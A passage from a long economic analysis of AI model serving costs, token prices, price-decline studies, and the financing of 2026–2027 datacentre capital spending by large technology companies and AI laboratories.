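- arithmetic time = 2 × number of parameters × number of users served at once ÷ arithmetic speed

Only the larger one matters, because the chip can fetch and calculate at the same time.

Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, has 70 billion parameters, which take up 70 gigabytes at one byte each. An H100 chip reads 3.3 terabytes of memory a second, so reading all the parameters takes 21 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one user's token takes only 0.07 milliseconds, so a chip with a single user would spend more than 99% of its time waiting for memory.

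Providers serve many users in a batch, so the chip fetches the parameters once and uses them for everyone's next token. Up to about 300 users, the arithmetic takes no longer than the fetch, so each extra user adds almost nothing to the cost. If the chip rents for $2 an hour, a million tokens would cost nearly $12 with one user and about 4 cents with 300. Beyond that, replies slow down and the cost per token stops falling.

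In practice the cost stays above 4 cents. An H100 has only 80 gigabytes of memory, and the parameters leave little room for 300 users' KV caches. Providers therefore spread the language model over several chips, which then spend time exchanging data. Erdil's full model accounts for this. The table gives its estimates for setups that balance speed against cost, with each H100 rented at $2 an hour.

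| Model | Tokens per second for each user | Users served at once | H100s | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 107 | 136 | 7 | $0.27 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 116 | 247 | 54 | $1.10 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 61 | 58 | 8 | $1.31 |
| GPT-4 | 61 | 213 | 100 | $4.53 |

OpenAI has not published GPT-4's design, so the last row rests on an assumption about it.

Large batches matter even more for models made up of many parts, called experts, where each token uses only a few of them. With few users, a chip may fetch an expert for only one or two tokens. The Chinese company DeepSeek spreads its models' experts over many machines, which greatly increases the batch size, according to *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025), an English copy of the company's technical notes from DeepSeek AI Insights. A provider with few customers can't fill such batches, so its costs are higher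 on the same hardware.

### Why output, long inputs and fast replies cost more

A model reading a 2,000-token input fetches its parameters once for all 2,000 tokens, but when it writes, each fetch produces only one token for each user in the batch. Output therefore takes more machine time per token, and providers charge more for it. *When to Compile a Computer-Use Agent?* (2026) gives output prices of 3 to 3.3 times the input price for three Chinese model families, GLM, DeepSeek and Qwen.

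Speculative decoding narrows the gap. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, much as it processes input. Erdil estimates that if the large model accepts 80% of the drafted tokens, Llama 3 70B can generate text 66% faster at the same cost per token, and Llama 3.1 405B twice as fast.

Long inputs make every later token more expensive, because the model reads the KV cache for all the preceding text each time it generates a token. In Llama 3 70B the cache is about 330 kilobytes per token. With 100 users who have each sent 500 tokens, the chips fetch about 16 gigabytes of cache and 70 gigabytes of parameters at every step. If each user has sent 10,000 tokens, the cache grows to about 330 gigabytes and the whole fetch takes 4.6 times as long. Batching doesn't reduce the cache fetched per user, since every user's cache is different.

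When a new request begins with text that the model has already processed, such as a company's standing instructions or the earlier part of a conversation, the provider can reuse the stored KV cache and skip the first stage for that text. Cached input costs a fifth of the normal input price for GLM, about a ninth for Qwen and about a thirtieth for DeepSeek.

A provider can speed up replies by putting fewer users in each batch or by spreading the language model over more chips. Using more chips shortens the memory fetch but adds communication delays, which outweigh the gain beyond 24 chips for Llama 3 70B on H100s. In a simplified version of Erdil's cost model, which ignores limits on how much data the chips can exchange, the fastest reply costs about three times as much per token as the cheapest.

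Customers seem willing to pay for speed, and Patel thinks so too. Erdil could match providers' 2024 prices only by assuming that a token's value rises with roughly the third or fourth power of its speed.

### The cost of a million tokens

Anyone who knows what a machine costs and how many tokens it produces can work out the cost per token:

cost per million tokens = machine cost per hour ÷ (millions of tokens per hour at full load × utilisation)

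Suppose an H100 produces 1,000 tokens a second, or 3.6 million an hour. Including its share of servers, network and cooling, the chip draws about 1.9 kilowatts, so electricity costs roughly $0.10 an hour at 5 or 6 cents per kilowatt-hour. The table also uses Patel's figures for the full cost and the highest recent rent.

| What the calculation includes | Cost per hour | Utilisation | Cost per million tokens |
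|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity only | $0.10 | 100% | $0.03 |
| Full cost over five years | $1.40 | 100% | $0.39 |
| Full cost over five years | $1.40 | 50% | $0.78 |
| Rent in a scarce market | $2.40 | 100% | $0.67 |

All four figures are correct, but they answer different questions. The 3 cents is the marginal cost on a machine that would otherwise be idle, so an owner with spare capacity at night gains from any sale above that price. (The true figure is a little lower, because an idle chip also draws some power.)

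The 39 and 78 cents are average costs, the amounts an owner must earn on each million tokens to pay for the chip over its life. The cost doubles when the chip is busy only half the time. Both figures are based on an assumed five-year life, and a shorter one would raise them.

The 67 cents is what the owner gives up by serving tokens when someone else would rent the chip for $2.40 an hour. An owner who sells tokens at 50 cents covers the full cost of a busy chip but would earn more by renting it out. When chips are scarce, this figure should guide the choice between serving tokens and renting out the chip, even though the owner never pays it.

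The rate of 1,000 tokens a second is only an illustration. If a chip costs $2 an hour, Erdil's cost estimates imply about 2,060 tokens a second per chip for Llama 3 70B and about 120 for GPT-4. At those rates and Patel's full cost, a million tokens from a chip that is always busy would cost 19 cents for Llama 3 70B and more than $3 for GPT-4.

### What a list price leaves out

A list price combines the provider's cost with its profit margin, and buyers see neither. They also can't see how busy the machines are. A provider with half-idle machines and a small margin might charge the same as one with fully used machines and a large margin.

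The price per token must also help pay for training, which is not part of the cost of serving. Training is a fixed cost, so the amount each token must contribute depends on how many tokens the developer sells. To recover $1 billion in training costs, a developer must earn $10 per million tokens above the cost of serving if customers use 100 trillion tokens before a better model replaces this one, but only $1 if they use 1,000 trillion.

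Buyers can't easily predict their bills, because many models reason at length before they answer and providers bill the reasoning as output even when they hide it. If a model writes 4,500 hidden reasoning tokens and a 500-token answer, the customer effectively pays ten times the list price of output for each token of the answer.

Models also use different tokenisers, the software that splits text into tokens. If one model's tokeniser turns a document into 1,300 tokens and another's turns it into 1,600, reading the document costs 23% more with the second model at the same list price per token.

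Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, names four discounts that can push real prices below list prices: lower rates for cached input, lower rates for work that can wait, commitments to buy a fixed amount, and private agreements with large companies.

A subscription has no set price per token. A customer who pays $20 a month effectively pays $2 per million tokens if they use 10 million, and 20 cents per million if they use 100 million.

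Cached input matters most for agents, which work through a task in many steps. *The Harness Effect* (2026) calculates that an agent's total input grows with the square of the number of steps, because at each step it sends the model the whole record of its work so far. If every step adds 2,000 tokens, ten steps take 110,000 input tokens and twenty take 420,000.

*Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) breaks down the spending of a coding agent that used the Chinese model Kimi K3 with little reasoning.

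| | Share of tokens | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh input | 6.6% | 19.6% |
| Cached input | 89.9% | 26.8% |
| Output | 3.6% | 53.6% |

The shares imply that, per token, cached input cost a tenth as much as fresh input and output cost five times as much as fresh input. Without the cache discount, the same work would have cost about 3.4 times as much. Output accounted for more than half of the cost but less than 4% of the tokens.

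*The Harness Effect* says that input makes up nearly the whole bill, because agents in commercial use send about 100 input tokens for every output token. That is true only before the discount for cached input. At Kimi K3's price ratios, output would make up a third of the bill if all the input were cached.

The number of tokens a task takes varies even more than the price of a token. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that coding agents' token use varied widely between problems and between repeated runs, and that runs using more tokens did not succeed more often.

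*Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) priced agents that answer questions about data, using list prices from October 2026. A task cost $8.46 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and about 5.5 cents with GLM, a ratio of more than 150. The gap may be larger, because GLM's usage records don't show cached tokens, which makes its cost an upper bound. Splitting the work among several agents multiplied the cost by 1.7 to 4.0 at the same list prices, depending on the group of models.

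Models of similar ability also differ in cost. The investor Tunguz compared GPT 5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which score within a point of each other on a widely used index of model ability. Running the index's tests cost $3,357 with GPT 5.5 and $4,685 with Claude Opus 4.8, or 40% more.

### What providers' own figures show about costs

The most detailed account of serving costs comes from DeepSeek, which published figures for one 24-hour period in early 2025. According to The Decoder, its models read 608 billion input tokens, 56.3% of them from cache, and wrote 168 billion. The service used an average of 226.75 machines, each with eight Nvidia H800s (a version of the H100 for the Chinese market), as a summary by yfgit2012 (2025) records. DeepSeek assumed a rent of $2 per chip per hour, so the cost for the day was:

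226.75 × 8 × 24 × $2 = $87,072

Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) lists the prices of DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, which was the more expensive of its two main models. If DeepSeek had charged them for every token, the day's revenue would have been:

| | Tokens | Price per million | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 342 billion | $0.14 | $48,000 |
| Fresh input | 266 billion | $0.55 | $146,000 |
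| Output | 168 billion | $2.19 | $368,000 |
| Total | 776 billion | – | $562,000 |

DeepSeek described the result as a profit margin of 545%, which is profit divided by cost. The gross margin, which is profit divided by revenue, is 84.5%.

The machines' output also supports the illustration above. The 1,814 chips produced 168 billion tokens in a day, or about 1,070 output tokens per second for each chip, in addition to processing all the input.

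According to Capital Brief's *China's DeepSeek reveals massive 'theoretical' margins*, DeepSeek acknowledged that its real revenue was "substantially lower" than the theoretical figure because its other model was cheaper, its website and app were free, and it gave discounts at night. DeepSeek would have broken even at 15.5% of the theoretical revenue, so it could have given away a large share of its tokens and still covered the rent.

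The calculation also favours DeepSeek because it counts only the machines running the service at any given time. At night, when demand fell, the company moved the others to research and training. A provider with no other use for those machines would still have to pay for them. The figures come from DeepSeek, cover a single day and exclude training and salaries.

Anthropic's gross margin seems to have been much lower, at about a third. In March 2026 Patel estimated, from press reports of that margin, that another $60 billion of revenue would need about $40 billion of compute to serve it.

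The $40 billion for Anthropic's compute is mostly rent, so it includes the cloud providers' profit. An H100 that costs its owner $1.40 an hour and rents for $2 earns a profit of 30% of the rent. If the same share applied to all of Anthropic's compute, the machines would cost about $28 billion, and Anthropic and the cloud providers together would keep 53% of Anthropic's revenue. A lab that owned its chips could report a much higher margin at the same token price.

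The prices of open models are a further check, because any company with chips can serve them and competition should keep prices near costs. Erdil compared the simpler version of the cost model with 2024 prices from one of the fastest providers, which charged 20 cents per million tokens for Llama 3 8B and 90 cents for Llama 3 70B. Both prices were less than twice the estimated rent of the chips. The comparison suggests that these prices covered the rent, but the rent is a calculated estimate, since nobody outside the provider measured its costs.

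### How fast prices have fallen

Estimates of the fall in token prices range from 7% a year to 900-fold a year, mostly because they measure different things.

| Study | Price measured | Period | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | a token from the cheapest model that reaches a fixed test score | April 2023 to March 2025 | 9-fold to 900-fold |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | completing tasks at a fixed level of performance | since 2023 | about 13-fold |
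| Gundlach and colleagues | running a whole test at a fixed score | April 2024 to November 2025 | roughly 5-fold to 10-fold |
| Zhu | a token at fixed ability, across the whole market | January 2025 to July 2026 | about 40% |
| Zhu | a token from the same model | January 2025 to July 2026 | 7% |

In its 2025 study, Epoch AI chose a score on a test and tracked the price of the cheapest model that reached it. How fast that price falls depends heavily on the test and the score. Epoch AI's later method also accounts for how many tokens each model uses and for different amounts of reasoning. In September 2026, it headlined the result as a price "falling 13x year over year".

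In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated the cost of running a test on each model by multiplying the tokens it used by the lowest price available at the time. They then estimated how this cost changed each year for models with the same score, including only models that improved on earlier ones in score or price. The cost fell 5.3-fold a year on difficult science questions (90% range 2.4 to 11.5) and 11.7-fold on competition mathematics (5.3 to 25.9). The estimate for software problems was 4.7-fold, but with only 13 data points, the range runs from 0.7 to 32, which includes the possibility of no fall.

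These price falls are for matching what earlier models could already do. Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, because the best models were larger and reasoned for longer. Gundlach and colleagues give an example of how both can happen. If the price of inference falls ten-fold but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much inference, the cost of the best score rises ten-fold.

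Zhu measured how prices changed across the whole market, not just how the lowest prices changed. Zhu estimated ability scores from 4,605 test results, matched them to 21,024 list prices from 86 providers, and calculated how the price of a given level of ability changed from month to month. That price fell about 40% a year, with a 95% range of 10% to 59%. Other reasonable ways of measuring ability give central estimates between 29% and 59%.

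Nearly all of that fall came from newer models offering more ability for similar money. The average list price rose slightly, and individual models hardly changed in price after their release. Half of the fall happened in two months of 2025, and there was no further fall from January to July 2026. The pause coincided with the rise in chip rents in early 2026, and scarcity is a plausible explanation, but Zhu's data can't be used to test it.

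Zhu also tried to measure the price of a completed task and withdrew an earlier result about it. The token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to all the earlier months. The estimates are consistent with either a rise or a fall in the price per task, so they don't contradict the 13-fold figure, which covers a longer period and mostly different models.

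The average price that customers pay per token depends on which models they choose. Fortune (2026) reported data from Ramp, a company that manages corporate spending, showing that American businesses paid an average of $1.15 per million tokens in March 2026 and 68 cents by September, a fall of 41%. At least part of the fall came from customers moving to cheaper models, since the most advanced models' share of use dropped from 53% to 45% in about a month.

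The price of a task can rise even when customers get a better deal. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that costs per task have gone up because models now complete longer tasks. On tasks long enough that a leading model succeeds half the time, using the model costs about 3% as much as paying a person, and that share has not increased. Epoch AI notes that harder tasks often need more steps, so their cost may stay high even as each token gets cheaper.

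### Whether companies sell tokens below cost

Critics say AI companies are selling cheaply to win customers and will raise prices later. *The Drugs Are Taking Hold* (DSHR, 2025) compares this to a drug dealer's free first dose. Mason, a blogger who rejects much of the case that AI is a bubble, still thinks the companies are openly using heavy subsidies as a strategy. Mason estimates the real cost of a leading model at about $6 per million tokens generated.

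That figure is plausible for a large model, though somewhat above Erdil's $4.53 for GPT-4 on H100s. But it doesn't show that the companies lose money on per-token sales, because the most expensive model in *Same Context, Different Agents* had a list price of $50 per million output tokens. Evidence from DeepSeek, Anthropic and the providers of open models also suggests that paying customers, as a group, cover the cost of serving them.

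The critics have a stronger case against subscriptions. At $6 per million generated tokens, a $20 monthly fee covers about 3.3 million. A person who asks a few questions a day will use far fewer, but someone who runs a coding agent for hours could use many times more. The company then loses money on heavy users and makes money on light ones. Whether subscriptions are profitable overall depends on how many heavy users there are, which can't be worked out from list prices.

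A company can earn a gross margin of a third on the tokens it sells and still lose money overall if it spends more than that on research, training new models and serving free users. So the claim that AI companies sell below cost is probably wrong for most sales by the token, but it can be right for some subscriptions and for a company as a whole.

### Whether falling prices prove falling costs

Some of the fall in prices reflects lower costs. Patel says OpenAI's GPT-5.4 is much cheaper to run than GPT-4 because it uses fewer parameters for each token, so one H100 can produce more tokens with the newer and better model.

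Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate costs from margins. They assumed that competition keeps the prices of open models close to cost, so if prices across all models fall faster than those of open models, the difference reflects shrinking margins. They then divided the price decline for open models by the improvement in hardware and attributed the rest to better algorithms.

| Source of the yearly fall | Science questions | Competition mathematics |
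|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Shrinking margins | 1.2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| All three multiplied | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |

On a logarithmic scale, shrinking margins account for about 9% of the fall in price on science questions and 37% on mathematics. The split is rough because the underlying estimates have wide ranges and providers of open models may have cut their margins too. But it shows how a price can fall nearly twelve-fold in a year while the cost falls less than five-fold.

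Shrinking margins can lower token prices only until those margins reach zero. Better algorithms can also lower token prices without making compute cheaper. Hardware contributed only about 1.4-fold to the ten-fold fall in token prices, so the fall doesn't mean that a dollar bought ten times as much compute.

Costs can also fall without any change in price. Zhu found that list prices of existing models barely moved, although providers keep improving the software that serves them. When costs fall and the price stays the same, the provider keeps the saving as a higher margin.

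When chips become scarce, compute can become more expensive without any change in the price per token. A provider that signed a long contract at $1.90 an hour pays 53 cents per million tokens at 1,000 tokens a second, while a competitor that rents today at $2.40 pays 67 cents. If both charge customers the same price, the competitor earns a smaller margin.

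## Whether revenue can pay for the growth

Customers who pay by the token mostly cover the cost of serving them, but someone has to pay for the chips and buildings before those customers arrive. Epoch AI estimated in May that the world's AI capex would approach $1 trillion a year in 2026. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* cites a World Bank figure of $118 trillion for world output in 2025, so that capex would equal about 0.85% of world output. Epoch AI also found that US investment in datacentres, computing hardware and networks reached 1.4% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7% before the boom.

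### Plans for 2026 and 2027

Four companies do most of the spending. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, counted more than $210 billion from them in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier.

| Company | Plan for 2026, in January | Plan for 2026, in October | Statement about 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion | "meaningfully more" |
| Alphabet (Google) | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion | will "increase significantly" |
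| Microsoft | at least $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion | – |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion | no figure |
| Total | at least $640 billion | $720–740 billion | – |

Microsoft cut its spending plan by $5 billion between July and October because outside suppliers were delivering capacity late. Oracle, the fifth large buyer, expects to spend $90–95 billion in its 2027 financial year, up from about $56 billion, according to IBTimes Australia's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle*.

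Forecasts of spending in 2027 are all above $1 trillion, though they cover different companies. The credit rating agency Moody's expects more than $1 trillion from these five and the cloud company CoreWeave, according to Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all’AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027*. Goldman Sachs expects $1.2 trillion from the five largest American cloud companies, according to the Saudi business newspaper الاقتصادية's *إنفاق عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي مرشح لتجاوز 1.2 تريليون دولار في 2027*.

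The bank UBS expects worldwide AI investment of $1 trillion in 2026, $1.4 trillion in 2027 and $1.5 trillion in 2028, according to Asianet Newsable's *UBS Projects AI Investment Surge to 1.4 Trillion Dollars by Year 2027*. If a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing power each year as the year before, the computing power added annually would grow about two-fold in 2027 and only 1.5-fold in 2028. Sales of AI chips have grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so UBS's forecast implies a marked slowdown.

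### Capex has passed cash flow

Until this year the largest buyers could pay for their datacentres from operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before investment. In June 2026 Epoch AI compared capital expenditure (capex) with operating cash flow at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, using their filings since the second quarter of 2023. Capex was growing about 70% a year and operating cash flow about 23%. Epoch AI projected that, if both trends continued, capex would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

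The five companies did spend more than they took in that quarter, $230 billion against $199 billion, according to figures from Binance Research, part of a cryptocurrency exchange, in CryptoPotato's *Big Tech Spent $230B on AI*. *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026) gives $556.9 billion of capex against $542.9 billion of operating cash flow for the first nine months of the year. A year earlier, the same companies had $143.5 billion left over. Advisor Perspectives (2026) reports that spending first exceeded cash flow in the second quarter, which fits both sets of figures if the first quarter's surplus was large enough.

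The shortfall is also larger than the trend implied. Capex was 16% above cash flow in the third quarter, a gap that Epoch AI's growth rates would produce about five months after capex overtook cash flow. Epoch AI had expected Alphabet's capex to exceed its cash flow in early 2027 and Meta's to do so in the third quarter of that year, but both already have. Only Microsoft still pays for its construction from operations, with $18.6 billion to spare in the quarter. Part of the shortfall is temporary, because a European Commission fine and purchases of inventory for chip sales also reduced Alphabet's cash flow.

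The gap will probably widen in 2027. If the five companies' operating cash flow in the fourth quarter matches the third, their total for 2026 will be about $740 billion. Growth of 23% would bring that to $910 billion in 2027, $290 billion less than Goldman Sachs' forecast for capex. But operating cash flow at the four largest companies grew only 10.4% over the year to the third quarter, according to 中财网's *AI基建狂飙推高资本开支 自由现金流承压但收入增速亮眼* (2026). At that rate, the shortfall would be nearly $400 billion.

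These companies can report a profit in a year when they spend more cash than they take in, because accounting rules spread the cost of a server over its life. Meta still has more than $82 billion in cash and securities (Phillips, 2026, *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*). But further growth now depends on outside investors.

### How debt and leases fill the gap

The five companies freed some cash by cutting share buybacks, which Ehsan calculates fell 83%, from $81.8 billion to $13.6 billion over nine months, although their dividends rose from $33.9 billion to $37 billion. Alphabet also raised $85 billion by selling shares, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*, and in October Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds, its first dollar bonds since 2017. CryptoPotato puts AI-related dollar bond sales at roughly $419 billion by mid-October,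 about 90% more than in the whole of 2025.

Cloud companies' commitments can be larger than their reported debt, partly because of datacentre leases. A company promises to rent a datacentre for ten or twenty years, and a developer borrows against the promise to build it. The rent starts when the building opens, and until then the lease mostly stays outside the company's reported debt. Moody's estimates that in mid-2026 the five companies had about $770 billion of adjusted debt and another $2.8 trillion of commitments largely outside that figure, including about $1 trillion of datacentre leases that had not begun. A later count in DonanımHaber's *Teknoloji devleri yapay zeka için 3 trilyon dolar daha harcayacak* gives $1.3 trillion of leases and $1.9 trillion of other purchases. Some of these commitments are unrelated to AI, such as content licences at Alphabet and Amazon, and some payments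 are decades away.

AI laboratories have less credit of their own, so they rely on their suppliers' credit. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how this worked for Anthropic. In November 2025, Anthropic announced a $50 billion investment in American computing infrastructure, when its annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled to a full year) was under $9 billion.

A company created for the deal borrows up to $34.5 billion to buy more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips, which it leases to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments repay the lenders, who can claim the hardware if the payments stop. Broadcom, which profits from each TPU, has promised to cover most of the remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt. The largest group of lenders with this protection accepted 5.75% interest, while those who lent the other $4.5 billion without it wanted 8.5%.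 Broadcom's promise explains only part of the difference, because the protected lenders also get their money back first.

Five project companies borrowed about $15.2 billion to construct datacentre buildings with 1.43 GW of IT power. Fluidstack, a cloud company, will rent the space and supply it to Anthropic, and Google covers part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying. The debt comes to $10.6 billion per gigawatt, most of the $12 billion per gigawatt that Epoch AI estimates for a site's building, land and utility works.

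Epoch AI concluded in August that financing was unlikely to limit the growth of frontier compute in the near term. Investors have since become more nervous. The Nasdaq fell more than 11% between early October and 19 November, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), and Alphabet's shares dropped 12.6% after it reported results. Even so, Anthropic's listing and the private share sales alongside it raised more than $107 billion, so that conclusion has held for the strongest companies.

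Under their supplier guarantees, Broadcom and Google would have to pay out when AI demand was falling, which would also hurt their own AI sales. The interest rates may not fully reflect this weakness. Moody's warns that if cash generation keeps lagging investment, higher borrowing costs could eventually slow spending, especially at companies with less financial room.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

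Anthropic's figures are now much better documented than OpenAI's, because a company must publish its accounts before it sells shares to the public.

| Company | Period | Revenue | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.59 billion | company filing |
| Anthropic | first quarter of 2026 | $4.73 billion | company filing |
| Anthropic | second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | company filing |
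| Anthropic | third quarter of 2026 | about $17 billion | company filing |
| OpenAI | September 2026, annualised | nearly $70 billion | unnamed sources, reported by Axios |
| OpenAI | October 2026, annualised | $50 billion | one unnamed source, reported by Reuters |

The Anthropic figures come from Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* and Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026). On OpenAI's revenue, Axios's *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (September 2026) conflicts with the October report in The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*. Reuters' source said OpenAI had told investors to expect $70 billion by the end of the year, so Axios's sources may have been describing that forecast. OpenAI declined to comment to Reuters.

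Anthropic's third-quarter revenue is equivalent to $68 billion a year. Together, the two companies take in roughly $120–140 billion a year, against AI capex of about $1 trillion. This comparison makes the gap look larger than it is, because the equipment will last for years and much of it serves advertising, video recommendations and other cloud customers.

Anthropic's revenue growth has slowed. Revenue rose 145%, or $6.9 billion, from the first quarter to the second, and about 47%, or about $5.4 billion, from the second to the third. Growth of 47% a quarter would still more than quadruple revenue in a year. A shortage of chips may have held sales back. In March, Patel thought Anthropic would struggle to find enough capacity for its customers. Anthropic estimates that 5–7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service, probably including rival laboratories that train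 models on its output.

Anthropic's headline loss of $104 billion for nine months is a poor measure of how the business is doing. Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026) reports that $94.3 billion of it reflected changes in the value of financing agreements, mainly notes that investors can convert into shares. These notes gained value as Anthropic did. Anthropic's operating loss for the first half of the year was $693 million.

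### The economics of one gigawatt

To pay for AI compute, revenue has to cover the capital cost of each gigawatt of IT power, which Epoch AI estimates at $38 billion on average, including $26 billion for servers and networks. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has put the cost of a gigawatt as high as $50 billion, according to The Information.

A laboratory that rents a gigawatt of datacentre capacity pays $10–13 billion a year. Hourly prices for single chips give a similar figure. A gigawatt runs about 688,000 H100s, and renting them out at $2 an hour each for all 8,760 hours of the year would bring in about $12 billion.

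The owner's yearly cost depends mainly on how long the servers stay useful. The table spreads the $12 billion for the building and site over 20 years and assumes that electricity costs 5 or 6 cents per kilowatt-hour. It leaves out interest, staff and repairs.

| Server life | Servers | Building | Electricity | Total yearly cost | Left from rent of $10–13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $8.7 billion | $0.6 billion | $0.4 billion | $9.7 billion | $0.3–3.3 billion |
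| 5 years | $5.2 billion | $0.6 billion | $0.4 billion | $6.2 billion | $3.8–6.8 billion |
| 6 years | $4.3 billion | $0.6 billion | $0.4 billion | $5.3 billion | $4.7–7.7 billion |

At the interest rates on Anthropic's chip debt, borrowing the full $38 billion would cost $2.2–3.2 billion in the first year and less as the owner repaid it. An owner therefore earns a reasonable profit if servers last five years, but little or nothing if they last three. At Huang's figure of $50 billion, if all the extra money went on servers, the yearly cost over five years would be $8.6 billion, and an owner would need rent near the top of the range.

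The laboratory then has to earn more than the rent from its own customers. The revenue it needs for a given gross margin is:

revenue = rent ÷ (1 − gross margin)

| Gross margin | Yearly revenue from one gigawatt |
|---|---|
| one-third | $15–19.5 billion |
| 50% | $20–26 billion |
| 70% | $33–43 billion |

This applies only to capacity that serves customers. A laboratory must also pay for the gigawatts it uses for research and training, which earn nothing directly. If it uses half its capacity for research, it needs a 50% gross margin just to cover the rent on all its capacity.

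Anthropic seems to be past that point. Its compute and infrastructure expenses rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, in the first nine months of 2026, which implies a total of about $18.8 billion, or 57% of revenue. In the third quarter it spent nearly $10 billion, an annual rate of about $40 billion, which is enough to rent 3 to 4 GW. Its annualised revenue was $17–22 billion for each of those gigawatts.

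Across the industry as a whole, revenue is further from paying for the growth. Buyers are adding about 20 GW of IT power in 2026, which would rent for $200–260 billion a year. Anthropic is now spending on compute at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year, and OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion in 2026. Together that would cover less than half the rent on the new capacity, and some of it already goes to older capacity. The rest has to come from other customers, the cloud companies' own businesses, or future growth.

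Goldman Sachs estimates that the largest cloud companies need about $300 billion a year of AI revenue to break even on their spending. That looks low. If two-thirds of the money goes on servers that last five years and the rest on buildings that last 20, each trillion dollars of capex adds about $150 billion a year in depreciation. Spending of more than $800 billion in 2026 and $1.2 trillion in 2027 would therefore add about $300 billion a year, before the cost of electricity and staff.

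### How long a chip keeps its value

Michael Burry, the investor who bet against American mortgages before the 2008 crash, argues that AI chips lose their value in three years or less. Nvidia releases a far better chip every two years or so. In Patel's example, an owner without a long contract who rented out an H100 for $2 an hour in 2024 would get $1 in 2026, once newer chips were plentiful, and 70 cents in 2027. If the rent were $1.40 in 2025 and 50 cents in 2028, it would average $1.12 over the five years. Buying and running the chip costs $1.40 an hour, so the owner would lose a fifth of that money.

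Patel thinks this would happen if buyers could get as many new chips as they wanted. Because they can't, the rent depends on what a customer can earn with the chip. GPT-5.4 is cheaper to run than GPT-4, and its tokens are worth more. Patel guesses that customers might have spent a few billion or tens of billions of dollars a year on GPT-4's tokens, and would spend more than $100 billion on GPT-5.4's. On this reasoning, an H100 was worth more in 2026 than in 2023.

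Rental prices have so far supported Patel. They rose 30% in early 2026, and H100s have been contracted at up to $2.40 an hour. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of Colossus 1, which opened in 2024, and part of Colossus 2. H100s installed in early 2023 have already passed Burry's three years and can still earn more than their full cost.

But these prices all come from a shortage, and from before the autumn's fall in technology shares. Burry's argument is about what happens to the chips' value once supply catches up. Memory makers expect to open new factories from 2027 and 2028, so chips bought now, at high prices, will be only one to three years old when the shortage could ease. Their owners are much more exposed to a fall in prices than anyone who bought an H100 in 2023. Alphabet generally writes off servers over six years, which would overstate its profits if Burry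 is right about the newer chips.

### Ten trillion dollars a year

Suleyman has suggested 200 GW of new capacity a year by 2030, which is close to Patel's ceiling for chip production. At $50 billion per gigawatt, that would cost $10 trillion a year, or 8.5% of the world's output in 2025. At Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt, it would cost $7.6 trillion a year, or 6.4%.

The rate of economic growth needed to pay for this depends on what share of output people would be willing to spend on compute.

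| Share of world output spent on AI capex | World output needed for $10 trillion | Growth per year, 2025 to 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85%, as in 2026 | $1,180 trillion | 58% |
| 2% | $500 trillion | 33% |
| 5% | $200 trillion | 11% |

The world economy normally grows about 3% a year after inflation. Even if AI's share of world output rose to 5%, six times today's share, the economy would have to grow more than three times as fast as normal. At normal growth, AI would need over 7% of world output in 2030.

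Investors might accept a share that high if the revenue followed. Each year's new 200 GW would rent for $2–2.6 trillion a year, so at a gross margin of one-third, annual spending on AI would have to rise by $3–3.9 trillion every year. If that money came entirely from new output, world economic growth would have to roughly double, to about 6%. If it came from wages employers no longer paid, AI would have to take over several trillion dollars' worth of additional work each year. After five years of building at this rate, AI revenue would have to be $15–19.5 trillion a year.

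Forecasts of AI's effect on the economy are much smaller. Anthropic's prospectus cites an estimate by the research firm IDC that AI will have a cumulative economic impact of $22.5 trillion through 2031, which Anthropic thinks is probably too low. Over the six years from 2026, that is less than $4 trillion a year for the whole economy, and AI companies would collect only part of it. If IDC is right, it wouldn't make sense for the world to spend $10 trillion a year on datacentres.

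### Why spending rises in steps

Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, says that a company with too little compute can't serve its customers, while one with too much can go bankrupt, according to Machine Heart's *How AI Companies Spending Billions Solve the ‘Buy Too Much or Too …’*.

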